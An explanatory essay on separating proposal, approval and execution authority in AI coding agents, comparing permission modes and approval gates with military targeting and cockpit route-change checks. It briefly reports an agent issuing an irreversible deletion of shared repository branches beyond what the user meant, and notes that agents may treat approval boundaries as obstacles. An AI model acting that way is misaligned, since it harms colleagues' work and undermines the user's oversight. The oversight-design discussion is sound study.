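# Separating Proposal from Execution Authority in AI Agent Workflows: Lessons from Military Targeting and the Flight Deck

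## What it means to separate proposing, approving and executing

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps, acting on files, websites or other software. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function (such as running a shell command, editing a file or sending an email) and gives its arguments. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. A coding agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times in one job.

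An agent's software can run a tool call immediately or hold it until someone approves it. Most coding agents hold at least some calls. A permission prompt shows the user each pending command and asks for a yes or no. In a plan mode, the agent investigates first, writes out what it intends to do and stops, and one approval then lets it carry out the whole plan. Armed forces choosing targets and airline crews working with an autopilot have used comparable arrangements for decades, and they have a long record of how approval goes wrong.

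### Three powers and one untidy repository

A *proposal* is a drafted action or plan that has no effect until it is authorized. *Authorization* is the decision to let a proposal go ahead, which can come from a person, a rule or another model. *Execution* is carrying out the action, and *execution authority* is the power to make an action take effect, as distinct from the power to propose it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Branches are named parallel versions of the project where developers keep unfinished work. Some exist only on one developer's machine, while others sit on a shared server where colleagues rely on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete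 command.

An agent with all three powers runs the command, and the branches are deleted. If authorization moves to the user, the command waits on the screen, and a user who meant only the local copies has a chance to notice that it targets the server, though they may miss it. If authorization moves to a rule that refuses every deletion on the server, the decision is instant and consistent, but the rule also blocks deletion of the two branches the user did want gone. A second model can weigh the command against the request. Anthropic built one and reports that it would block this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have had only local branches in mind.

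Execution authority can move too. The agent might give the user a list of branches to delete by hand, or run under an account that has no right to delete anything on the server. A careless approval then does much less harm, because the agent cannot act on it. Or the user might name the exact branches at the start, which makes the user the proposer and leaves the agent only to delete them. These arrangements change how many parties have to make a mistake before a colleague loses work, but they don't make the agent better at judging which branches are old.

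Plenty of agent software does not separate these steps. In *Faramesh*, a paper from the company that builds the system it describes, Fatmi (2026) argues that current frameworks combine proposal and execution in a single step, treating any action the model proposes as admissible. In Fatmi's view, conventional access control does not solve this because it checks who may act, not whether a particular action should happen. For example, an agent logged in as a developer passes every check the developer would pass.

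Fatmi's remedy enforces this separation with a gate. The gate rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that differently worded versions of the same request come out identical. It checks that form against the current policy and the state of the system, then permits the action, refuses it or defers it to a human. If it permits the action, it issues a signed token tied to that exact action, and the executing component rejects anything without a matching token. In the company's own tests, all 10,000 attempts to bypass the gate by calling a tool directly failed. The design guarantees only that a decision comes before each action, not that the action is a good idea.

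### Consent, exception and the ground between

Research on cockpit automation distinguishes between *management by consent*, in which the machine acts only after the operator agrees, and *management by exception*, in which it acts unless the operator objects. If the operator doesn't respond, the machine therefore acts only under management by exception.

*Action approval* requires a separate decision on each step. It is the purest form of consent, and the permission prompt is the standard example. *Plan approval* is harder to classify because one decision covers a whole sequence of steps before any of them runs. The operator consents to the plan, but the steps may then run without further approval unless the operator interrupts, so control over individual steps can become something like exception.

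*Standing permission* goes further in the same direction. It is a rule set in advance that lets a class of actions run without further approval. A user can create one by answering "Yes, and don't ask again" to a prompt of the kind described in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Other standing permissions take more deliberate work. A profile of the kind described in OpenAI's *Permissions* can let commands write anywhere in a project, deny them access to the files that usually hold passwords, and limit them to a list of named internet domains. In each case the operator consented once, perhaps months ago, to a category of actions. The operator may still watch the commands scroll past, but that gives them little chance to veto one. Standing permission therefore gives the operator less control than management by exception does, at least if exception means that the operator hears of each action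 in time to veto it.

Standing permissions are also common and often broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed any command outright. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can launch any other command. So for close to half of these users, "asks before running commands" no longer described the product well.

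### The modes on offer in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, each offer several arrangements for proposing, approving and executing actions. The table simplifies the makers' documentation, and Claude Code's modes have many exceptions.

| Mode | What runs without a fresh decision | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading files, read-only commands | The user, step by step |
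| Claude Code: acceptEdits | The same, plus edits and common file commands in the working directory | The user, step by step |
| Claude Code: plan | Reading; edits wait for the plan | The user for the plan; a second model or the user for exploratory commands |
| Claude Code: auto | Reading, edits in the working directory | A second model |
| Claude Code: dontAsk | Whatever Manual allows unasked, plus actions approved in advance | Nobody; the software refuses the rest |
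| Claude Code: bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | Nobody, apart from a few built-in checks and the user's own prohibitions |
| Codex: Ask for approval | Edits and routine commands in the workspace | The user |
| Codex: Approve for me | The same | A reviewer agent |
| Codex: Full access | Everything | Nobody |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates two of the three powers. The sandbox limits execution authority by fixing what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy governs authorization by fixing when Codex must stop and ask. In the standard setup, Codex works freely inside the project folder and asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Switching to the automatic reviewer changes only who answers these requests, not the sandbox boundary.

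Codex and Claude Code both have a plan mode. OpenAI's *Best practices* says that Codex's version gathers context, asks clarifying questions and builds a plan before implementation, and recommends it for tasks that are complex or hard to specify. In Claude Code's version, according to Anthropic, the agent reads files, runs shell commands to explore and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source until the user approves. The block on edits does not apply in a terminal session where the user has made bypassPermissions available. Because exploratory commands run during planning, plan mode does not guarantee that nothing happens before the user approves.

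At the approval screen, a user can approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it but still review each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor before deciding. The first two options approve the same plan but lead to quite different supervision, because each sets a different permission mode for the session. A user can also approve the plan by mistake, because Shift+Tab, which switches modes elsewhere in the program, approves it at this screen.

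Default approval settings have changed quickly. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* described Claude Code as asking by default before every file write and shell command. By August the company was making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, partly because users approved nearly every prompt anyway, and it now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex retired its strict "untrusted" policy, which ran only known-safe read operations without asking, and also removed a shortcut that many scripts used to run the agent with no prompts. Claude Code still offers action approval by a human, the arrangement most people picture when they hear "human in the loop," but new users no longer start in that mode.

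### What the separation is often mistaken for

Telling a model to ask first does not divide authority if nothing stands between its tool call and the execution. A capable model will usually comply when a user types "don't push anything until I've looked at it," but the model itself must remember the rule that restrains it. Fatmi points out that prompts work upstream of execution and cannot enforce a refusal once a request has gone out. OpenAI adds that the main agent is optimized to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

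Claude Code's auto mode partly separates proposing from approving. When the user states a boundary in conversation, a second model treats it as a reason to block matching actions, even if the agent judges that the condition for lifting it has been met. But the boundary exists only in the transcript, so it can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

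A person can also review an agent's changes after they are made. The acceptEdits mode is for people who prefer this to approving each edit, and OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists a command that shows everything changed since the last saved version. Reviewing afterwards seems sensible for edits to files under version control, which are easy to undo, but it can't undo a password leak or a sent message.

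The line can be hard to draw because the same review may come after one action and before another. Developers usually submit finished changes as a pull request, which asks to merge them into the shared version of the code. A colleague who reads it is reviewing completed edits and authorizing the merge before it happens. The distinction between an opinion and an authorization also applies here. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that the company's AI reviewer would include in every review an assessment of whether the change was ready to approve. That assessment alone does not count toward the approvals a merge requires. A separate setting, off by default, lets the reviewer give an approval itself.

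The last of these lookalikes is a general power to stop the system. A stop button works only if someone is watching and realizes in time that something is wrong. Pressing it halts harmless work along with harmful work and doesn't undo either. Management by exception can feel similar, but there the operator learns of a particular action before it takes effect and can object to that action alone. Any serious deployment should also have a stop button, but it doesn't replace a decision on the branch deletion before the command runs.

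### An old idea, and why targeting and the flight deck

Accountants call the underlying principle separation of duties. The clerk who enters an invoice does not approve the payment, and neither of them reconciles the bank statement. Fraud then takes two people instead of one, and a second person has a chance to catch an honest mistake. Computer security adopted the idea long before AI agents existed. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys to open. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duty a central part of their account of how businesses protect data from fraud and error. Claude Code's auto mode applies the same rule by default, blocking the agent from approving its own pull request and from merging one that no human has approved.

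Bookkeeping is an easier case than agent workflows, however, because an invoice can usually wait a few days and the approver sees a manageable number of them. Agents, as Fatmi notes, propose actions faster than people can review every one. Military targeting and the flight deck are closer comparisons because people there must make decisions while the situation changes. In targeting, some people find and develop a target and others hold engagement authority, the delegated power to order or carry out an attack on it. The target may be moving while they decide. In an airliner, the pilot flying controls the flight path while the pilot monitoring checks, calls out and usually handles the radio. The two must agree on what they have told the automation to do while the aircraft keeps moving.

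Military targeting and civil aviation both put the division of authority in writing, so people can later tell who was supposed to check what. Both also investigate when that division fails. Civil aviation is more open about its findings because accident investigators routinely publish their reports, while armed forces release what they choose to. Even so, both fields have documented approval under time pressure for far longer than people have been approving coding agents' actions.

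## How military targeting divides authority into stages

When US forces plan an air strike, the analysts who propose the target, the commander who approves it and the crew who attack it are usually different people, often working days apart. *Targeting* is the military term for choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. The response may be a bomb, radio jamming, a cyber operation or a meeting with a local leader.

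The 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* gives a detailed public account of the targeting process. A newer edition has replaced it, so some details may have changed. The main stages are probably the same, because the US Air Force's more recent *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* also sets them out, and adds more on who may order an attack. Allies work from NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), to which the United States attached reservations. The detailed US manual for fast-moving targets, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. The public texts set out who should decide, and practice in a busy operations center may differ.

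### From guidance to an approved list

The joint force commander is the central figure and leads all the US forces assigned to an operation. Subordinate component commanders lead the land, sea, air and special operations forces. The air component commander works from an air operations center, where staff from all the services plan and run air missions. The joint targeting cycle has six phases, which the table divides further to show where proposals and decisions occur.

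| Step | Who proposes or prepares | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | The commander's planning staff | Joint force commander |
| Target development and nomination | Intelligence analysts and targeting specialists | Component commanders and other nominating bodies choose what to put forward |
| Validation | The same specialists present the candidate | Joint force commander, or a board or subordinate with delegated power |
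| Choice of weapon and collateral damage estimate | Weapons specialists and certified analysts | Component commander, subject to later approval |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Nobody; the lawyers advise |
| Approval of the priority list | Usually the air component | Joint force commander or a delegate |
| Tasking order | Air operations center staff | Air component commander |
| Execution | The crew's unit plans the details | The crew, within set limits |
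| Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | The responsible commander, if they recommend another attack |

The commander uses the guidance at the top of the table to set goals, rank priorities, specify how certain an identification must be, list the actions that forces may take against targets, and name anyone else who may validate targets or approve the list. Many later decisions are quick because the commander has already made part of them in the guidance.

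Poor guidance wastes the proposers' work. In the Joint Staff J7's *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018), trainers who observe joint headquarters report that specialists without clear direction develop whatever targets they think are important, which the trainers call "a time consuming, manpower intensive, but futile task." They also warn against pulling all target development up to headquarters. One task force's operations chief told them that centralizing this work can miss opportunities that subordinates see best.

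Analysts who identify a possible target open an electronic folder for it and record what it is, what it does for the enemy and where it is vulnerable. US intelligence agencies may then check the analysis, a step called vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against using it for every target, because that would take scarce reviewers away from the targets most likely to be misidentified or to also have civilian uses. The agencies' findings clarify the risk of a strike but do not bind the commander, who cannot use them to share responsibility for the strike.

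Even if analysts have described a target correctly, it must still pass validation, which tests whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The rules of engagement are the directives that define when and within what limits US forces may fight. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list, or onto the restricted target list if it carries special restrictions, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a requirement to coordinate with a particular agency. Anyone who wants to exceed a restriction must go back to the headquarters that imposed it. Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites generally belong on a separate no-strike list. Validation continues after a target has passed, until forces have attacked it or dropped it from consideration.

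Validating a target does not schedule an attack on it. Components nominate targets for a particular period, and staff, usually in the air component, merge the nominations into one draft ranking. The draft often holds more targets than the available aircraft can reach, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. After a briefing on the reasoning behind the choices, the joint force commander approves, rejects or changes the draft. A target above the line may still not be attacked if something more urgent appears.

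Military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement throughout the targeting process, and they review both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces. Their role in the published process is advisory, so a commander can in principle overrule them but is then responsible for the decision.

### Five orders at once

The US Air Force calls this planned route *deliberate targeting*. It applies when staff find a target early enough to include it in an air tasking order, which assigns tasks to every aircraft in an operation for a set period, normally 24 hours. Staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours developing each order, and a new order takes effect every day, so about five are in progress at any time. On a Wednesday, for example, staff would be assessing the results of Tuesday's order, running Wednesday's, producing Thursday's, choosing targets and weapons for Friday's and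 setting objectives for Saturday's.

The US Air Force attributes the length of the cycle to physical constraints. Aircraft need crews, fuel, weapons, tankers and escorts in the right places, often across long distances, and the components have to coordinate their plans. Even if a commander approved every list instantly, the cycle would still take most of the three or four days.

Deliberate targeting can also handle targets that move. Planners can prepare an on-call mission, in which the action is ready but its timing is left open. For example, they might watch an ordinary building that becomes a target only when a certain person or piece of equipment arrives. The commander's staff settle most of the questions in advance, and the crew or the operations center waits for the condition to be met.

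### Engagement authority passes to the crew

After the joint force commander approves the planned missions, the air component commander passes engagement authority to the operators who will carry them out. The US Air Force says this authority "normally resides with the weapon system operator" for planned events in the order being carried out. A crew on a planned mission therefore doesn't usually need to radio for permission before attacking.

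Crews act within limits set by other people. The rules of engagement apply to every mission, the order they fly under comes with special instructions, and an airspace control order regulates how they use the airspace. If the assigned target is no longer viable, targeting staff on the ground should have alternates ready to assign. Plan approval is thus followed by bounded delegation, in which the crew makes the remaining decisions within limits it cannot change.

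A user who approves a coding agent's plan and then lets it work in auto mode delegates in a similar way, except that the agent is executing its own plan, whereas a strike crew usually did not propose its target. The crew's unit receives the order from outside and should check it, including the coordinates, elevation and collateral damage considerations, and resolve any errors or conflicts. This gives the unit another chance to catch a mistake during execution, if it has time and a source of information other than the order.

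Delegation is partly a precaution against losing contact. The US Air Force expects capable enemies to disrupt its communications and wants crews and local commanders to be able to continue when they cannot reach headquarters. If every attack needed live approval from headquarters, an enemy could stop attacks by jamming communications.

Even planned targets must be checked again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the final steps of finding, identifying and tracking to these targets too, which confirms earlier decisions and sometimes leads to a change or cancellation. Identification continues during the engagement in case something on the ground has changed.

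### The same questions in minutes

*Dynamic targeting* covers targets outside the day's plan. Some are new, while others were already on a list but did not make the plan, or were in it until their status changed. According to the US Air Force, the steps are the same in substance as in deliberate targeting, but their timing differs. Staff may have to finish in minutes work they would otherwise spread over days.

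There are six steps, which the services call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess:

1. Sensors detect something that may be a target.
2. Staff confirm its identity and position, and estimate how long it will remain open to attack.
3. Sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, staff may have to return to the first or second step.
4. Staff validate the target, check the restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a means of attack and obtain approval.
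5. Someone with authority orders the engagement, and the crew carries it out.
6. Staff judge what happened and may recommend another attack.

The fourth step compresses most of the deliberate process. The combat operations division, the part of the air operations center that runs the current day's operations, has to validate and prioritize targets, work otherwise handled through the validation board and the priority list. To save time, staff work on several steps in parallel, and software such as the US military's Maven Smart System can speed up parts of the work.

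The joint force commander can also delegate authority down to the air component commander, who can delegate it again to the director of the operations center or the chief of combat operations. The US Air Force says engagement authority should go to the command post that has the best information and can speak directly to the crew. A crew attacking a target that was not in its orders at takeoff may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. Sometimes the operations center gives the crew engagement authority, along with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon.

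Proposal and execution are least separated when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. An armed drone can detect, identify and attack a target with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process." Its operators then come close to both proposing and executing the attack. The rules of engagement still bind them, but fewer outsiders review the target before the attack.

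When staff must act quickly, they may also know less about the target when they attack, although the general standards for intelligence stay the same. They have less time to consider which weapon suits the target or to coordinate with other forces. The US Air Force lists friendly fire, civilian harm and breaches of the law of war among the risks to weigh, alongside the danger of letting the target escape. It wants commanders to say in advance how much risk they will accept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise say the key to success is doing as much of the coordination and decision making as possible beforehand.

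The dynamic route therefore depends heavily on the deliberate one. In *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, a student paper, Army warrant officer Rodriguez (2024) argues that leaders who treat targeting as purely dynamic take longer to coordinate and lose targets. This is plausible because if nobody has settled priorities, restrictions and delegations before a target appears, staff have to settle them while it gets away.

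### More expected harm, a more senior decision

Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians or to objects that are not lawful targets. Trained and certified staff estimate it for each weapon that planners might use against a target. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, a separate instruction issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the method.

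Versions of that instruction from 2009 and 2012 have become public, and both have five levels of analysis. At the first level, an analyst identifies the target and makes an initial check for protected sites and civilians nearby. At the next three, the analyst estimates whether the damage would reach them, using increasingly specific information about the planned attack. At the fifth, the analyst estimates casualties. The analyst stops at the first level that shows a low risk, so an isolated bunker may need only a quick check while an apartment block may need all five. The levels measure risk, and commanders use the rules of engagement to set who decides at each level, typically reserving the higher levels for more senior officers.

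The Secretary of Defense and the President are above the military chain. Regional commanders set criteria for *sensitive targets*, and if a strike's expected collateral damage exceeds them, the Secretary or the President makes the decision. Political fallout, environmental damage and hostile public opinion can also make a target sensitive. The decision on a strike near a neighboring country's border could therefore go to the Secretary or the President even if nobody expected the strike to hurt a civilian.

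During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders had to refer any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for approval, The New York Times reported that July. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and every one received approval. The approval rate does not show whether officers lower down had already discarded the bad proposals or whether Rumsfeld's review made little difference.

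By 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were warning that neither a mechanical process nor a casualty estimate alone should determine whether to strike or to refer the decision upward. One reason is the legal principle of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The same casualty estimate could be acceptable when the target is a missile about to launch but unacceptable when it is a parked truck.

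Escalation also conflicts with the idea that authority belongs with whoever has the best information. The Secretary of Defense can weigh consequences that a duty officer can't, but the duty officer is watching the live video. The conflict is sharpest for a target that is both sensitive and *time-sensitive*, meaning the joint force commander considers it important enough to divert forces for an immediate response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a ballistic missile site where the collateral damage estimate exceeds the limits in the rules of engagement. The missile calls for a decision within minutes, even though the risk to people living nearby is a reason to refer that decision to someone far away.

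### One fuel yard, two routes

Suppose an enemy army stores fuel in a walled yard at the edge of a town, two streets from a clinic. The case and its timings are invented.

In the deliberate version, analysts working for the land component trace fuel from the yard to enemy tank units and nominate the yard as a target. The clinic is already on the no-strike list. A board validates the yard but restricts which types of weapon forces may use there. On Tuesday the joint force commander places enemy fuel near the top of the priorities in the guidance for Friday. On Wednesday air planners compare two permitted weapons and find that one would probably damage the clinic and the other would not. They choose the second, which keeps the estimated collateral damage below the level that would send the decision to a higher authority. A lawyer reviews the proposal, and the commander approves the target list,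 which includes the yard. On Thursday the air operations center issues the order, and the crew's unit checks the coordinates.

When the crew arrive early on Friday, they hold engagement authority. If the yard looks as they expected, they attack without asking anyone. If they see ambulances parked inside, they should hold off, because the commander's approval rested on facts that may no longer be true. If they see fuel trucks leaving by the main road, they would normally need new clearance to attack the trucks, since the approved target was the yard.

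Now suppose nobody knew about the yard. On Friday afternoon a surveillance drone spots fuel trucks pulling in, and analysts think they will leave within 40 minutes. The combat operations team confirms what the trucks are and keeps the drone overhead. Staff find the clinic on the no-strike list, check the rules of engagement and estimate the damage while a colleague looks for an aircraft. The nearest one is on its way to a less important target, which will have to wait. After 25 minutes the chief of combat operations, acting under delegated authority, approves the attack. The crew receive the order, confirm the target and attack.

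The chief had to answer much the same questions as the commander on Wednesday, but with a few minutes of video instead of a folder analysts had built over days. If the trucks had parked against the clinic wall and no available weapon could hit them without damaging the building, the estimate might have exceeded the regional commander's criteria. The chief would then have had to send the decision up toward the Secretary of Defense, knowing that the trucks might leave before an answer came.

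## How a flight crew confirms a change before the aircraft acts on it

An airliner in cruise usually follows a route the crew have stored in its flight management computer, which guides the autopilot from one *fix* (a named point on the map) to the next. Changing that route takes only a few keystrokes, so pilots do it in stages to make sure they both understand and agree to the change before the aircraft turns.

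An air traffic controller issues a *clearance*, which authorizes the flight to follow a particular route or fly at a particular altitude, but the controller can't operate the aircraft. The crew can refuse a clearance they find unacceptable. If they accept it, they have to turn the controller's words into settings, and a mistake in the settings can send the aircraft somewhere the controller didn't authorize.

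### From clearance to execution

Suppose a controller clears a flight to skip several fixes and fly straight to one further along its route. The pilot monitoring repeats the clearance over the radio. This *readback* lets the controller correct a name or number the crew misheard. The pilot flying has been listening too, and repeats the important part aloud in the cockpit.

One pilot then types the change into the computer. On a Boeing 737 MAX, the new route does not take effect until a pilot pushes a separate key marked EXEC. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the word MOD appears in front of the page title while a change is pending, and a pilot can restore the original route with a prompt marked ERASE.

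After one pilot types in a change, the other checks it before either presses EXEC. The second pilot can compare the entry with the clearance and the chart, look at the proposed route on the map display, and object while the aircraft is still on its old course. After one of them presses EXEC, both watch whether the aircraft does what they expected. The US aviation regulator's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (FAA, 2017) mentions airlines that teach a similar sequence as "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene." Monitoring matters because some inputs take effect only after a delay, so an error may not show right away.

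The typed route is a proposal, the other pilot's agreement is the authorization, and the EXEC key carries the change out. The computer separates entering a route from activating it, but either pilot can do both, and the key works whether or not the other pilot has agreed. The flight deck has no equivalent of the signed token in Fatmi's gate, so getting the second pilot's agreement depends on training and airline rules.

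### Three loops and who takes part in them

In *Flight Crew Cooperation during live Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication trials*, Goteman and Dekker describe this shared checking as three loops. They call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying," an older term.

| Loop | What it establishes | Who takes part when the clearance comes by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | The crew received the clearance the controller gave | The controller and both pilots |
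| Intent | Both pilots know what the pilot flying is about to do | Both pilots |
| Action | The pilot flying has set the right value | Both pilots, checking the aircraft's guidance system |

An altitude change on one observed flight, during the descent into Amsterdam, shows how the loops work. The controller told the crew to descend to 25,000 feet and turn to a new heading, and the pilot monitoring read both instructions back. The pilot flying wanted to be sure of the altitude, so the pilot monitoring asked the controller again and got the same answer. The pilot flying waited for that answer before selecting the autopilot mode for the descent and announcing it.

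Pilots set altitudes like this one on a panel, not on the computer's route pages, so there is no MOD label. The pilot flying sets the number, and the pilot monitoring looks at it and calls "checked." Because the pilot monitoring has spoken to the controller, heard the pilot flying's intentions and seen the value on the panel, they are part of all three loops and can notice when the panel doesn't match the clearance.

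### When the clearance arrives as text

Controllers can also send routine clearances as text messages, using a system called controller-pilot data link. It is now mandatory in most of Europe's airspace, according to the aviation news service AIN's *Eurocontrol Issues CPDLC Datalink Guidelines for Aircraft Operators* (2026). Text avoids the problems of accents and bad reception, and a pilot who forgets a number can reread it on the screen. But the only sound is an alert, so the pilot flying no longer overhears the clearance.

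Goteman and Dekker studied how this affected checking between pilots. Over 11 months, one of them rode in the cockpit on 10 ordinary airline flights through airspace where controllers were trying out data link. About half of the flying time was outside that airspace, which let them compare text with voice. The pilots had written information about the system but no hands-on training before they first used it, and the airline had given them no new procedure for sharing messages.

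On eight of the ten flights, the pilot handling a message read it aloud before replying. On the ninth flight, for example, the pilot monitoring announced a descent to 25,000 feet and sent the reply "WILCO," short for "will comply," only after the pilot flying had said yes and set the altitude. The crews restored this missing part of the check themselves, and did so more consistently as they gained experience. On the later flights, the pilot monitoring almost always read the message aloud and waited for a nod, a word or the new altitude to appear on the panel.

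On the other two flights this broke down, mostly when the crew were busy. Some pilots replied "WILCO" quickly without telling their colleague. On the sixth flight, the captain was talking to the cabin crew when a new route clearance arrived, and the copilot, who was flying, accepted it immediately to avoid interrupting. The captain checked what had happened as soon as the conversation ended. Until then, the controller had a clear acceptance, but only one pilot had taken part in the decision. If such a crew then forgot to climb or turn, the controller could notice, but a forgotten radio frequency change would be much harder to detect.

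For legal reasons, pilots in the trial had to confirm each data link clearance by voice as well as by text. In two cases this extra check interrupted their coordination and left them unsure who was doing what. Ten flights at one airline can't establish how often crews make mistakes with data link, but they show that a more reliable link to the controller can weaken coordination between the pilots.

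If one pilot misreads a message aloud, a pilot who only listens will get it wrong too. *Data Communications Human Factors* (Baker, DiMare and Boehm-Davis, 2013) tested three procedures in a desktop simulator with 18 pairs of airline pilots. In one, the pilot monitoring read the message aloud and the pilot flying only listened. In another, the pilot flying also read it silently afterwards. In the third, both pilots read it silently, one after the other.

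Most pilots (83%) preferred to hear the message and then read it themselves. That procedure also produced the most departures from instructions, 82, compared with 68 when both pilots read silently and 24 when only one read. Usually the pilot flying read along instead of waiting, so both pilots were looking down at once. Several times, the pilot flying started to carry out the clearance after hearing it but before reading it. Baker and colleagues recommended that both pilots read silently first, then one state the clearance aloud and the other confirm it. This is a sensible compromise, but neither of their two experiments tested it.

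L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026), which draws on FAA material, tells both pilots to read each message independently and silently, then agree on what it means. For a new route, they load the message straight into the flight management computer, review the result, execute it and only then send their acceptance to the controller. This order prevents the crew from accepting a route and then forgetting to enter it. The system allows extra time for replies to route messages so that crews can make these checks.

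Loading the message avoids typing errors, and on some aircraft the pilots cannot see the full route until they have loaded it. On those aircraft, pilots use the pending stage both to read the proposal and to approve it. Crews can still make mistakes by acting on the message's wording alone. L3Harris warns that some have read "CLEARED TO" a fix "VIA" a route as permission to fly straight to the fix, and have executed a direct course that the controller never authorized. Messages of this type now include an instruction to load the new route.

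### Challenge and response

Crews also confirm changes in stages when they prepare the aircraft for takeoff or landing, which involves many settings. A pilot first makes the settings from memory in a fixed sequence called a *flow*. The crew then go through a shorter checklist of the most critical items. One pilot reads out each item (the challenge), and the other verifies it and replies with its state (the response). The checklist reviews settings that have already been made, but the crew should complete it before they start the takeoff or landing.

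The FAA recommends that the response give the actual setting. If the challenge is "Autobrake," a good answer is "RTO," the setting for a rejected takeoff. "Set" or "checked" is less informative, since a pilot can say either without noticing which setting the switch is on. The "checked" that closes the action loop has the same weakness. Naming the value gives the other pilot something to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone looked, and pilots who do look sometimes see what they expect to see.

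Other recommendations deal with attention. If an interruption leaves the crew unsure of their place in a checklist, they should repeat that section from the beginning. Running the taxi checklist while the aircraft is moving divides the crew's attention between the list and the taxiway. The checklist should end with a spoken completion call, printed as its last line, because crews are more likely to leave something out without it.

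The FAA also advises against using the checklist as the cue to change the aircraft's configuration. For instance, crews should lower the landing gear at a defined point in the approach, then use the checklist to verify that it is down. If the checklist were the only reminder, a crew that forgot it would miss both the action and the check.

### American Airlines Flight 965

On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending toward Cali, Colombia. Cali's airport lies in a long valley between mountains that reach 14,000 feet, and its controllers had no radar. The flight had taken off almost two hours late, and the captain wanted to save time so the delay would not cut into the flight attendants' required rest. The first officer was flying, while the captain monitored and handled the radio. The *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's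 aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, describes what happened next.

The crew had programmed an approach to runway 01, which they would land on from the south. The controller cleared them to the Cali beacon, just south of the airport, and told them to report passing Tulua, an earlier beacon to the north. The captain read this back as "cleared direct to Cali VOR," repeated the instruction about Tulua and asked if it was all correct, and the controller replied, "Affirmative." The captain then programmed a direct course to Cali, and neither pilot noticed that the computer had removed every fix along the way, including Tulua.

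About a minute later, the controller offered a straight-in approach to runway 19, the same strip from the opposite direction. The pilots accepted after a four-second discussion. They then had only a few minutes to find another chart, reprogram the computer, check radio frequencies and descend faster. The new approach began at Tulua, which was no longer on their programmed route.

The captain asked to go direct to Rozo, a beacon close to the runway, and then fly the arrival procedure named after it. The controller again answered "affirmative." He later told investigators that the crew's requests made little sense but that his English was too limited to question them.

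On the approach chart, Rozo's identifier was the letter R. One of the pilots (investigators did not establish which) typed R into the computer and chose the first of the 12 beacons it listed with that identifier. This was Romeo, in Bogota, about 130 miles away. Rozo was not on the list because two beacons in the same country could not share an identifier in the database, and Romeo already had R. The crew did not know that a pilot could call up Rozo only by typing its full name.

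The airline required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a course change through the computer. Whoever entered R executed the change without doing either. The aircraft turned left, toward Bogota and the mountains, and kept descending.

About a minute into the turn, the first officer asked where they were. Both pilots tried to work out their position relative to Tulua, which was already behind them. The crew began turning back to the right 98 seconds after the left turn started, according to *B752, vicinity Cali Colombia, 1995* in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. They were now well east of their proper course, with high ground between them and the runway, and they were still descending.

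An automatic terrain warning sounded about 13 seconds before the recording ended. The crew applied full power and raised the nose, but they did not retract the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had extended to descend faster. The aircraft struck trees near the top of a ridge at about 8,900 feet. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. Investigators could not determine whether the aircraft would have cleared the ridge with the speedbrakes retracted.

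### What a second look could have caught

Investigators later repeated the entry in a simulator. When they typed R, a white dashed line ran off the map toward the east-northeast. When they executed the entry, the line became solid magenta and the simulated aircraft turned. The pending line was clearly wrong because Rozo was to the south. The coordinates were wrong too, since Romeo is more than two degrees of longitude east of Rozo. The other pilot could have caught the error by looking at the line before agreeing to the change, without knowing anything about the database.

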